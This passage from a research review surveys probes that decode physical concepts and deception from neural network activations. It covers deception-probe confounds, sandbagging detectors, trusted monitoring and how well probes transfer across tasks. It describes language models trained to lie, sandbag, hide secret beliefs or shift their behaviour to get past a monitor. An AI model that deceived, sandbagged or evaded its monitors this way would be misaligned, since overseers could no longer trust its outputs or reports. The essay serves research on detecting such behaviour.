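A second experiment comes closer to testing a physical concept. The same participant watched an object roll or fly towards another and either hit or miss it. Decoders trained on rolling objects predicted the outcome for thrown ones 300 milliseconds before contact, and decoders trained on thrown objects predicted it for rolling ones 400 milliseconds before contact. This transfer held among neurons that had responded more strongly to physics in both earlier tasks, but not among neurons that had responded more strongly to the control conditions.

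### Physical plausibility in video models

Recent work on video models mostly tests whether they distinguish possible events from impossible ones, such as an object vanishing. V-JEPA, a model from Meta, learns by predicting its own representation of hidden parts of a video. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) used the size of V-JEPA's prediction error as a measure of surprise. With no training on the task, V-JEPA picked the impossible video in 98% of pairs on one benchmark, IntPhys, but in only 62% on another, InfLevel, where guessing would give 50%. The score comes from the model's own predictions, so it can't reflect something a probe learned, but the gap between benchmarks suggests that the ability depends heavily on the kind of scene.

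Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, examined the internal representations of its successor, V-JEPA 2. They used pairs of videos that are identical until something impossible happens in one of them. The accuracy of linear probes for plausibility rose from near chance to 85–95% about a third of the way through the network. A ball's direction of motion became readable at the same depth, while its speed was readable from the earliest layers.

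The probe directions for plausibility and motion were nearly perpendicular, with only 7% to 13% of the plausibility subspace projecting onto motion direction. The team takes this to rule out the possibility that the model reuses its representation of motion to judge plausibility, as one might expect of a physics simulator. But low overlap does not rule out reuse, because a network can compute a concept from its ingredients and write the result along a new direction, as the danger neuron does. Plausibility and motion also became readable at the same depth, which is better evidence that neither feeds the other, though one could still feed the other within a few layers without being detected.

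Plausibility judgments and the readout of motion direction do depend on shared mechanisms. Suppressing attention between nearby points in space and time at that depth cut accuracy on plausibility from 78% to 62% and almost eliminated that readout, but barely changed recognition of objects in still images.

The model encodes neither plausibility nor motion direction along a single line. The team had to remove about 20 perpendicular directions before probes could no longer read plausibility, and 40 to 50 before they could no longer read motion direction. A monitor that tracked only one of these directions would miss most of what the model encodes about either property.

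How well a model seems to understand physics also depends on the probe. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026) compares linear probes with probes that use attention to combine information across a whole video. The table gives the paper's best results for two models. VideoMAE learns by filling in missing pixels.

| Model | Matched pairs, linear | Matched pairs, attention | IntPhys2, linear | IntPhys2, attention |
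|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 48% | 95% | 48% | 65% |
| VideoMAE | 36% | 92% | 31% | 74% |

A pair counts as correct only if the probe classifies both videos correctly, so guessing gives 25%. IntPhys2 requires both possible clips in a group of four to score above both impossible ones, which happens by chance one time in six. On IntPhys2, VideoMAE looks clearly worse than V-JEPA with one kind of probe and better with the other. An attention probe may also do some of the combining itself. The 95% accuracy was measured on familiar kinds of scene, because the training and test pairs came from the same sources and question types.

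### Vision-language models and block towers

Models that take both images and text can answer questions about stability directly, so researchers can compare what they can decode from the models with how the models answer. The benchmark *PhysVista* (October 2026) finds that such models recognise the contents of videos well but still reason incompletely about the physics.

The older models relied on visible cues much as people do. Han, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *From Diagnosis to Improvement*, tested models on the ShapeStacks towers. All nine open models answered "unstable" more often when blocks were visibly out of line, and most also did so as towers got taller. Fine-tuning raised one small model's accuracy from 52% to 77%, while OpenAI's o3 scored 64%. The fine-tuned model scored 66% on simpler two-dimensional towers and 51%, about chance, on stacks pushed by an outside force.

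In *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) used linear probes to read a tower's stability from every layer of Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. The probes were much more accurate than the model's own judgments. In these images, only the top block was out of line. Nothing rests on that block, so local and global stability always agree, and the probes can't show which of the two the model represents. The team suspects an even simpler cue, since a few pixels along the middle of the image are enough to give the answer.

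Fine-tuning on stability judgments raised the model's accuracy to 94–97% on new images of the same kind, but the model was only about 60% accurate on photographs of real towers. A version trained to move the top block to the best position did so perfectly. Both tasks depend on how far the top block is from the centre, yet after supervised training on moving the block, the model judged stability correctly only 62% of the time.

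Training did carry over to the new task in an older model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. After being trained to move the top block, it learned to judge stability in fewer steps than the original model. Part of this advantage came from having already learned the answer format, but it was still ahead after 100 steps, when the original model was also formatting its answers correctly. A model can therefore fail a new task outright even when it has a representation that it could use after a little more training.

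## What deception probes respond to

Researchers can label a tower as stable without knowing anything about the network they are probing. Deception is harder to label because it depends partly on what the speaker believes and wants, which a transcript doesn't record.

### The parts of deception

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. This takes a false or misleading message, a belief of the speaker's own about the truth, a belief about how the listener will take the message, and an aim to mislead. These parts can come apart:

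| Case | False message | Knows the truth | Expects the listener to get it wrong | Wants that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | yes | no | no | no |
| Actor playing a liar | yes | yes | no | no |
| Doctor whose accurate diagnosis will probably confuse the patient | no | yes | yes | no |
| "I haven't touched the vase today", from the person who broke it yesterday | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Ordinary lie | yes | yes | yes | yes |

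Only the last two cases are deception. Definitions of lying often depend on just the first two columns. For example, *Tall Tales at Different Scales* treats lying as a mismatch between stated and actual beliefs and requires intent only for deception, so the actor counts as a liar under its definition.

Training sets for deception probes usually contain little besides lies and honest answers. These are two of the sixteen possible combinations of four yes-or-no properties. As with the lion scenes, many different rules therefore fit the labels perfectly (here 16,384).

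Researchers train truth probes on true and false statements, so the probes respond only to whether the message is true. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) tested them on models that mislead without saying anything false, as in the vase case. Some of the three open models did this reliably, particularly with a few examples in the prompt. The truth probes were significantly better at detecting lies than at detecting this kind of deception. Even a perfect truth probe would classify a misleading but true statement as true, so this gap is not a defect in the probes. Berger suggests adding such cases to the training data and looking for representations of second-order beliefs (beliefs about what someone else believes).

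### What comes with a lie in the training data

Deceptive examples also tend to share features that aren't part of deception, such as an instruction to lie, a role to play, a fixed answer format or a wrong answer. One widely used training set consists of true scientific facts, each placed once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest, so it contains no lies. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained a probe on this data for *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* and noticed that it responded far less to ordinary chat answers unrelated to deception. They suspected that it partly detected text about deception, whether or not the text was deceptive.

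von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested this probe and others on role-play. They gave three models system prompts (instructions that precede the conversation) for 15 characters who deny established facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. Each model answered about 100 questions per character, once in character and once as the default assistant. The team counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the default assistant consistently says.

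In this form, the system prompt alone gives the label away. The team therefore also placed both answers after the same character prompt, so that a probe had to judge the answer itself. Three further tests set truth against something that usually goes with it:

- Likelihood. The prompt contains earlier questions with false answers and a scoring rule that rewards them, so the model expects another false answer.
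- Persona belief. The model plays someone like Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13 but has no instruction to say so.
- Compliance. The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The right answer comes in round brackets and the wrong one in square brackets.

The table gives the AUROC for ranking true answers above false ones in Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
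|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Role-play in which a character gains by honesty or by deceit | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Honest and dishonest answers to identical prompts | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
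| The same, plus questions with orders to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The probes perform similarly when the two answers have separate prompts. When both answers share the same prompt, the probe trained on instructions and the one trained on "Did you lie?" fall below chance, while the performance of the two trained on contrasting answers or statements hardly changes.

The compliance column is harder to interpret. Every probe in the table except the last ranks an incorrect answer in the requested brackets above a correct answer in other brackets. von Klinski and colleagues suggest that confusion with compliance helps explain the failures on the characters, where the truthful answer also disobeys the prompt. But the probe with the lowest compliance score, 0.03, has one of the best scores on the characters, so probes probably respond differently to obeying a format and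 staying in character. In a newer model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three tests almost perfectly and still scored only 0.17 on the characters, so something the team hasn't identified must be causing that failure.

Another probe shows why a high score on such a test can mean little. Built from a single yes-or-no question, "Are you being deceptive?", it scored 0.96 on compliance, but 0.20 on the characters with separate prompts and 0.00 on persona belief. When truth and compliance always disagree, a probe that tracks compliance with the sign reversed will look like a truth detector, just as $-N$ gets a perfect conflict value in Klein's example.

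The team's own probe, in the last row, was also trained on questions whose system prompt demands the wrong answer. The false answer to these questions follows instructions and is over 99% likely, so neither property can serve as a proxy for truth. The three perfect scores follow almost directly from that design. The 0.98 on the characters is better evidence, because the training data included no characters.

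Still, it is evidence about truth. The team dropped questions that the assistant got wrong, so the assistant's belief and the facts always agree in the test, and we can't tell from the scores which one the probe follows. The probe also doesn't cover the listener's beliefs or the aim to mislead. The team counts a role-played falsehood as a lie because it can do a user the same harm as a deliberate one. That is a sensible reason to flag it, but the detector would still miss the vase example.

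### When the truth and the expected answer coincide

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, works through the most extreme case, in which two labels never differ in the training data. In Jayabahu's game, the system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and someone then asks for it. The model should give the true bit to an ally and the opposite one to a rival. For a model that plays without mistakes, there are four situations:

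| Listener | Secret bit | Answer the game requires | Answer the model gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies, because the model is honest in those. In the two ally rows, the bit, the required answer and the model's answer are identical. Training a probe for the truth is therefore the same calculation as training one for the required answer, and both produce the same probe. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

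The two names imply opposite results on rival trials. If the probe's score follows the bit, it is higher in the fourth row than in the third, and its AUROC for truth is 1. If the score follows the required answer, the order is reversed and that AUROC is 0. The two labels are opposites on these trials, so any probe's AUROCs for truth and for the required answer add up to 1.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B on this game by reinforcement learning until it answered every rival falsely. At the final layer, the probe trained on allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth on rival trials. The activations still carried the truth, since the AUROC would be near 0.5 if that information were gone. At 0.006, the probe ranks almost every pair in the wrong order, and flipping its sign would give 0.994. A probe trained on both allies and rivals recovered the bit from the same activations with an AUROC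 of 1.000.

The second probe had the advantage of training on about twice as many examples, including labelled rival trials, which nobody would have for a model that hasn't yet been caught deceiving. The prompt also states the bit, so the probe may just read a copy of it. Jayabahu tested this with a version in which the model must infer the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. In a Gemma model instructed to deceive rivals, the probe was at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. This is evidence against simple copying, but none of the models deceived reliably when they had to infer the bit.

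The result shows that a score below chance is poor evidence that the truth has disappeared. It doesn't show that the model represents the truth as a separate feature, because the truth bit is the XOR of the required answer and the listener's role, and linear probes can often decode XORs that serve no obvious purpose in the model.

Small changes in wording can decide which label a probe ends up following. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 variants of the instruction to deceive rivals and trained a new ally-only probe for each. Their AUROCs for the truth on rival trials ran from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe, trained once on a reference prompt and then left alone, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all of them. On one variant, the new probe and the fixed one both classified every held-out ally trial correctly, yet they scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials. An ordinary accuracy check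 on honest conversations would have found nothing wrong with either. Researchers who retrain a probe for every prompt or model can therefore mistake a change in the probe for a change in the model. (A fixed probe isn't always better. One trained on stated bits fell to 0.282 when another model had to infer them.)

Jayabahu also tested probes trained to distinguish honest instructions from deceptive ones. The probes still distinguished the instructions when the inserted answers stated no value and so couldn't be lies.

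### A detector that learned which model was writing

The way researchers assemble a test set can also introduce nuisances. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity* (2026), Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues built a detector for sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming, for instance on a test of dangerous abilities. Their detector reads embeddings of the finished text, not the suspect model's activations.

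The detector caught 89% of the sandbagging when the test mixed outputs from different models, but only 2% when the honest and deceptive texts came from the same model. It also separated honest texts by one model from honest texts by another, so it had learned to recognise the models by their writing.

A probe on a single model's activations can't make quite this mistake, because the model is always the same. But a probe trained to separate a model fine-tuned to deceive from its honest original might well make it, since fine-tuning can change activations in ways unrelated to deception.

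Lin and colleagues found another confusion in trusted monitoring, where a model that developers trust rates the outputs of one they don't. The trusted model tended to rate wrong answers as more suspicious (r = −0.66 between correctness and suspicion), but a model can answer wrongly either because it is sandbagging or because it doesn't know the answer. Sandbagging can still be detected. A method that checks whether a model answers consistently in different contexts caught 67% of it with 5% false alarms.

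### The labelling problem

Jayabahu could separate truth from the required answer because the game fixes both. With real deception, someone first has to decide which examples are deceptive, and Smith and colleagues regard this as the main obstacle to progress. In the lion example, anyone can see whether the glass is there, but three of the four parts of deception are inside the speaker, so labeling an example requires knowing what the probe was supposed to detect.

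Misleading behaviour can be a learned habit rather than deliberate deception. A dog that whines to go out and then plays in the garden may be fooling its owner, or may have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, habit is the likelier explanation. Smith and colleagues raise the same question about a model that screens loan applications. Its training rewarded bias against some nationalities and penalised any mention of them, and the model came to describe applicants of those nationalities more critically. It may have planned to get past the monitor, or it may just have learned to use a harsher tone for those applicants.

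Role-play can also be hard to distinguish from deception. In one scenario from MASK, a popular honesty benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent who must answer the President's questions about a possible breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that everything was secure and described its own rigid posture and steady voice. MASK would count this as dishonest, though it reads like fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was likely to have written such prompts, AI safety researchers were among its most common guesses.

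A prompt can also change what a model believes. Gemini almost always dropped its MASK roles when told it could stop role-playing. But after a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, it was very hard to get it to say otherwise, so it may be sincere when it calls itself Qwen.

The usual way to label lies is to ask a model a question neutrally, ask it again under pressure, and call a contradiction a lie. EleutherAI's *Aletheia Retrospective* describes a lie-detection contest that took its labels from the model's consistent answers without pressure. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, did something similar for lies in 12 settings and then had GPT-5 review the candidates, which changed about a quarter of the labels. Some of the labelling errors were due to chance. A hint about the user's opinion sometimes shifts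 an unsure model's answer at random, and a rule that counts every shift towards the user as flattery will mislabel half of those random shifts. The classifiers that Hopkins and colleagues trained on the reviewed labels still seemed to learn the surface form of each setting, and did poorly on kinds of lie they hadn't seen.

One response is to give up on intent and look only for statements that the model believes to be false. In the forum discussion of *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, a researcher who works on lie detection defends this option, arguing that we can measure whether a model believes many factual statements. Smith and colleagues think it helps but has most of the same problems, since it still depends on beliefs. Another commenter questions the distinction between deceiving and playing a deceiver. On this view, a model trained only to predict text has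 no real self behind its roles, and the assistant persona may be just another role, though a very likely one. What matters for safety is whether the model would stop playing the deceiver when the stakes became real, as a decent actor would.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out in *Did you lie?* that proving a test model is lying requires showing that it believes the opposite of what it says, which is already a form of lie detection. Test sets will therefore lean towards lies that some method can detect. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to misbehave in secret, and for most families found only limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. Asking the model is also unreliable, since an ordinary Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed to hidden goals and similar faults on 17% to 27% of questions.

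Their solution was to train 13 models that discuss a secret openly in their written reasoning but deny it in their answers. Models in one family were trained to believe that the user is a particular gender. They use this belief when it is relevant but deny having it when asked. As a further check, the team gave the models tasks in which the secret would affect the answer without anyone asking about it. This is probably the best evidence of belief so far, but it has a drawback that Smith and colleagues had pointed out. If every labelled deception appears in the written reasoning, a probe can succeed by detecting deception that the model has put into words, so its success doesn't show how well it would detect deception that the model leaves unwritten.

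Even with perfect labels, it would be unclear what there is to find inside the model. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* distinguishes describing a system by its beliefs and aims from describing it by its algorithm. In the convenient case, one internal variable corresponds to one mental state, as a refusal direction seems to correspond to a decision to refuse. Deception may instead be a bundle of simpler capacities, such as modelling the user, modelling oneself and hiding one's reasoning, each with its own variable. Or there may be nothing specific to read, as in a chess program that finds good moves by search without storing any single fact that marks a move as good. The post compares looking for such a fact to the search by Gilbert Ryle's visitor to Oxford, who sees the colleges and libraries and then asks where the university is.

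A commenter objected that this asks for too much. If simple beliefs, such as that Paris is the capital of France, have their own variables, then a detector could catch every case in which a model believes one thing and says another, which should cover strategic deception too. The reply gave reasons to doubt both steps. A belief such as "this safeguard is adequate" may not have its own variable, even if beliefs about capital cities do. And someone who says whatever the listener wants to hear, without caring whether it is true, misleads without believing the opposite. The reply to another comment conceded that a probe trained on labelled examples might not need any of this theory. It would still need a working definition of lying, and in practice that definition comes from behaviour.

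## Whether deception probes carry over to new kinds of deception

Researchers train a probe on one kind of deception and test it on another to learn whether it has found the model's representation of deception or only adds up ingredients that usually accompany it. They similarly test whether a signal for unstable objects also works for unstable people. A probe that has found the representation should work wherever the model deceives, including in settings unlike the training data, while one that adds up ingredients should fail where those ingredients no longer accompany deception. Either result can still mislead researchers about what the probe detects.

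A difference-in-means probe shows why. Let $\delta_A$ be the average activation on deceptive texts minus the average on honest texts in the training data, and let $\delta_B$ be the same difference in the test data. The probe's direction is $\delta_A$, so deceptive test texts score higher than honest ones by $\delta_A \cdot \delta_B$ on average. Suppose $d$ is the direction of a deception feature, and $n$ and $m$ are the directions of two ingredients, say long answers and formal wording. All three have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other.

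| Case | $\delta_A$ | $\delta_B$ | $\delta_A \cdot \delta_B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deception feature, same ingredient in both datasets | $1.5n$ | $1.5n$ | 2.25 |
| Deception feature, ingredient reversed | $d + 1.5n$ | $d - 1.5n$ | −1.25 |
| Deception feature, different ingredients | $d + 1.5n$ | $d + 1.5m$ | 1 |

In the first case, the network has no feature for deception, but the probe transfers well because lies are longer than honest answers in both datasets. In the second case, the network has such a feature, but the probe gives lies lower deception scores than honest answers because lies are longer than honest answers in the training data and shorter in the test data.

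### From plain facts to insider trading

The best-known success is Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe for Llama 3.3 70B, which they trained on true facts preceded by instructions to be honest or dishonest. They left out the last few tokens of each fact, so that after "The blue whale is the" the model could still finish truthfully or falsely. They then tested the probe on longer scenarios. In the insider trading scenario, the model is a trader that has used inside information and has to report on the trade. In the sandbagging scenario, it is told to do badly on some tasks and normally on others. In the role-play scenario, it plays a character who would gain by lying. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs above 0.96 for the probe on insider trading and sandbagging, and *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*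 (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) reports 0.964 on role-play.

A one-line fact shares almost no vocabulary with a trader's report, so the probe can't have relied much on wording or topic. It could still have relied on information from the prompt that remains in the activations, since prompts that lead to deception often include a reason to deceive.

Bajwa and Poesio repeated the design on the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, using two test sets that differ in whether the prompt or the answer changes. In AI Liar, each of 27 scenarios occurs twice with the same question and answer, and only the background in the system prompt makes the answer honest or deceptive. The training pairs work the same way. The best probe score was 0.992 on AI Liar and 0.706 on the role-play scenarios, where the prompt stays the same and the answer changes. A probe that mostly detected traces of the prompt would produce this pattern.

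Bajwa and Poesio attribute the shortfall from 0.964 to model size, which is plausible, but the tests also differed. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues scored the model's own responses, while Bajwa and Poesio used an honest and a deceptive completion for every scenario. A larger model doesn't remove the problem either, since von Klinski and colleagues' probe of this kind performed below chance on the 70B model when both answers followed the same prompt.

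When deployed models deceive, they usually haven't been told to. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared deception with and without instructions in Llama 3.1 70B. Every system prompt contained a scenario and a true fact. Some prompts told the model to be honest, to make something up or to leave something out. Others only gave it an incentive to deceive, and a language model then judged whether Llama had done so.

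| Training data | Test data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.981 |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 0.918 |

An instruction to lie may be a strong ingredient. A probe trained on instructed deception can rely on that instruction, which is missing from the spontaneous cases, while a probe trained on spontaneous deception can't have learned to rely on it. Luikham suggests that the spontaneous traces are subtler, or that noisier labels kept the probe from relying on details of one setting. The gap between the two directions of transfer was much wider for probes that had to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty. Probes trained on spontaneous responses classified 92% to 100% of each type correctly in the instructed data, but those trained on instructed responses recognised only 16% of fabrications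 and 39% of omissions in the spontaneous data.

The deception directions from the two settings had a cosine of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with 0.01 for unrelated directions. If each direction consists of a common part and an unrelated part, a cosine of 0.5 means that the common part makes up about half of its squared length. But the common part may not represent deception, because the prompt contains the true fact in both settings. Every deceptive answer therefore contradicts or omits something the model has just read, and the common part could represent that instead.

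### Across models, formats and languages

Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, tested whether a probe from one model works on another. Different models have activation vectors of different lengths, so a probe can't move between them directly. Nyoma ran the same 48 neutral prompts through each model, took the resulting activations $a_1, \dots, a_{48}$, and described any other activation $x$ by how similar it is to each of them:

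$$r(x) = \big(\cos(x, a_1), \dots, \cos(x, a_{48})\big)$$

These lists have 48 entries in every model, so a single probe can take any of them as input. Three small models (Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B) received plain questions about 24 facts to elicit honest answers. To elicit lies, the same questions were placed in a story that required the wrong answer. In a second format, the model had to win a bluffing game by making the user believe something false.

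The lie prompts were also longer than the honest ones (about 73 tokens versus 43 in the language test), so Nyoma added neutral filler to the honest prompts in a second run.

| Change between training and test | Mean AUROC | With prompts of equal length |
|---|---|---|
| Model family | 0.933 | 0.87–0.90 between Qwen and SmolLM2; pairs with Phi-3 collapse or invert |
| Model family and format | 0.821 | – |
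| English to Russian, Chinese, Spanish or German (Qwen only) | 1.000 | 1.000 |

With filler, transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 dropped from 0.96 to nearly 0. Filler doesn't make an honest answer deceptive, so something other than deception must have driven those scores. Phi-3 seems unusually sensitive to the filler, and Nyoma leaves that case unresolved.

The perfect scores across languages are weaker evidence than they seem because one prompt asks a plain question and the other asks for fiction, even though the prompts are equal in length. A multilingual model may represent a request for fiction similarly in every language, in which case a probe for that request would transfer perfectly. The 0.821 on the bluffing game is better evidence because the game has different wording, although it also asks the model for a falsehood.

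Nyoma's other detector measures how poorly a response's activations can be summarised by their eight strongest directions, without using a trained direction. In each pair of responses, it labels the one with the higher value as the lie. It was right for every pair, including those with lies that the models invented for the game. To check that the detector wasn't just responding to wrong answers, Nyoma compared a GPT-2 model that lies after a trigger word with one that had only learned the same wrong answers. The measure was more than twice as high for the first model, but only that model's prompts contained the trigger word.

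### Where transfer fails

Natarajan and colleagues applied Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method to Gemma 2 9B and tested the probe on ten datasets. Its AUROC averaged 0.689, ranging from 0.984 on a game in which the model has to convince a user of something to 0.374 on questions from MASK. On sandbagging, it was 0.518. Probes trained on the individual datasets reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations contain enough information to separate the two classes, but the transferred probe uses the wrong direction.

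In one of Natarajan and colleagues' examples, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson, and a customer asks whether the company knew about the 737 MAX's software problems. The probe flagged the truthful answer as deceptive. They suggest that the probe treats the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. This resembles the confusion between deception and compliance in von Klinski and colleagues' tests.

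The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions accounted for 71% of the variance in performance across 2,000 probes, while the choice of facts accounted for under 3%. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that these probes detect the intent to deceive rather than the content of the text. But Noël's results on evaluation awareness suggest a different explanation, that a probe built from one pair of prompts largely reflects those prompts.

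They also wrote instructions for 16 specific types of deception, such as bluffing and concealment. Choosing the best of the resulting probes for each dataset raised the average AUROC to 0.797, but that choice used the test labels. On new scenarios written for each type, where no such choice was needed, the matching probe was among the best three for eight of the 16 types. By chance, this would happen for at most about three types. Specialised probes therefore help somewhat, though another type's probe often works just as well.

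Detectors that read text also have trouble with new kinds of deception. Hopkins and colleagues report that detectors tested on Liars' Bench, a benchmark covering six kinds of scenario (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025), failed to generalise across types of lie. To test whether the cause was training on lies scripted by researchers, they fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to say whether they had lied, using lies the models had produced themselves. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the half of the lie types used in training but stayed at 0.70 to 0.75 on the other half, and adding more types to the training data didn't help.

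Detectors tended to transfer between types of deception that were similar on the surface. Training on cases where a model denied being able to produce ASCII art helped with cases where it played chess badly on purpose, and both involve a claimed inability. Training on factual lies didn't help with role-play. These detectors are fine-tuned models that answer a question, so their results are only indirect evidence about directions in activations.

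In one of the settings, the model picks an answer that the prompt marks with a star, then justifies it without mentioning the star. Hopkins and colleagues point out that the computation that produces the explanation may have no access to the star's influence. If so, the model isn't hiding anything, and a detector trained to flag the explanation has to learn some other cue.

Probes transfer even worse from role-play to sandbagging. On five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, probes trained on role-play responses scored between 0.157 and 0.273 on sandbagging, so they ranked the deceptive responses well below the honest ones. Reversing the sign would give 0.73 to 0.84, but knowing to reverse it requires labelled sandbagging data. The role-play responses are free conversation, while the sandbagging responses are mostly structured answers to multiple-choice questions. An ingredient that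 accompanies deception in one dataset and honesty in the other would invert the scores, as in the second row of the table at the start of this section.

However, the inversion can disappear when the probing setup changes. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) reports a score of 0.606 for one of the five models, Llama 3.1 8B, using the same collection of data but a different layer and setup. For another of the five, averaging the activations over the last four tokens instead of the whole response raised the score from 0.221 to 0.577.

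### Training on more varied text

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) looks for the cause of such failures in four Gemma 3 models, from 1 to 27 billion parameters. Probes were trained on plainly worded answers to factual questions, given after instructions to be honest or dishonest. They had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on new answers of the same kind. Changing the style of the answers, such as to slang or pirate talk, cut the average to 0.759 in the 4B model and 0.485 in the 27B model. When the training data included four styles, the probes scored 0.979 and 0.983 on four styles they hadn't seen.

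The recovery shows that the signal survives a change of style and that the first probes had relied on something that doesn't. It says less about deception, since the contrast in every style still comes from an instruction. In 29% to 41% of the cases labelled deceptive, the model in fact answered correctly despite the instruction, and this made no difference to the AUROC. A probe for actual lies should have done worse on those cases. (Uncertainty is an unlikely explanation: removing the part of the score that tracks the model's uncertainty about its next token lowered AUROC by at most 0.004.)

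The same work rejects the idea that deception lies along a single direction. When a probe could use only the one direction of greatest variation in the activations, it scored 0.61 to 0.80. With five such directions it scored above 0.90 in every model. But this doesn't show that deception needs several directions. A linear probe on five components computes

$$w_1(u_1 \cdot x) + \dots + w_5(u_5 \cdot x) = (w_1u_1 + \dots + w_5u_5) \cdot x$$

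which is a projection onto a single direction. The original probes, with their scores of 0.998, also read one direction each. The result shows only that the best direction isn't the one along which activations vary most, and there is little reason why it should be. Transfer between kinds of deception is a better test. There, too, a single direction failed, and retraining the probe at the layer that suited the new data didn't help.

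### Keeping only the components that transfer

Yoo and Skapars asked whether a probe trained only on role-play could work on other kinds of deception if it ignored the right parts of the model's activations. They split the role-play activations of Llama 3.1 8B into 100 principal components, then added components to the probe one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improved performance on part of the target data. They still fitted the probe's weights on role-play alone.

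| Method | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on all activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Components chosen from their descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Probe trained on the target data | 0.936 | 0.869 |

About 15 components were enough to reach nearly all of the possible performance. The components that transferred were not the ones the ordinary role-play probe relied on most.

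The choice of components is evidence against these few containing the concept. The search selected no component for all three target datasets (the third asks the trader to confirm that it used no inside information). It selected five for two of the three, and random picks of the same sizes would give about four. The two insider-trading datasets had none in common. Different sets of components may do equally well, so this doesn't prove that the datasets share nothing. But a search over 100 components, guided by target labels, can also succeed by finding correlates of lying in role-play that happen to have the same sign in the target data.

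The method in the second row of the table uses no target labels. Yoo and Skapars had a language model describe each component from the examples that activated it most and least, and kept the 19 components that it rated most likely to transfer. This closed 78% of the gap to the label-guided choice for insider trading but only 25% for sandbagging. The descriptions are about denying or deflecting rather than giving details, and about hedging like a press office. These are correlated ingredients, ways of talking that often accompany deception, though honest people also deny things.

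### Truth directions of different breadth

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) study truth in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, with lying as a special case. They trained a probe for Llama 3.3 70B on each of five types of true and false statement: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Each probe worked well on the other four types, but the probes mostly failed, with AUROCs of about 0.55, on two further kinds of lie. In one, the model changes its answer to match that of a user who claims expertise. In the other, the prompt asks for what a dishonest person would say, so the user expects a false statement and a true one counts as the lie.

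A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each one. Ying and colleagues take this as confirmation that general truth directions exist and that the single-dataset probes merely failed to find them. Successful joint training doesn't establish that the network uses a common direction, though they are right that failed transfer doesn't rule one out. Suppose that lies differ from honest answers along $n$ in one dataset and along an unrelated direction $m$ in the other. A probe along $n + m$ then works on both, even though the datasets share no direction. Ying and colleagues also suggest that their general directions may be sums of specific ones.

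In the reversed dataset, the lie is a true statement, while in the other datasets it is a false one. A probe that classifies both correctly has to read the XOR of "false" and "the prompt asks for dishonesty". As with other XORs, the fact that a probe can read it doesn't show that the network uses it.

To find directions that work on different numbers of datasets, Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all the datasets together, projected out its direction, and repeated this several times. The first direction was 85% to 100% accurate depending on the dataset, and further perpendicular ones also worked broadly. After removing the directions common to all or several datasets, they still found directions that were accurate on one dataset and near chance on the others. They also erased one type of truth and checked which probes still transferred. From this, they estimated that most of the information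 was in directions shared by three to six datasets.

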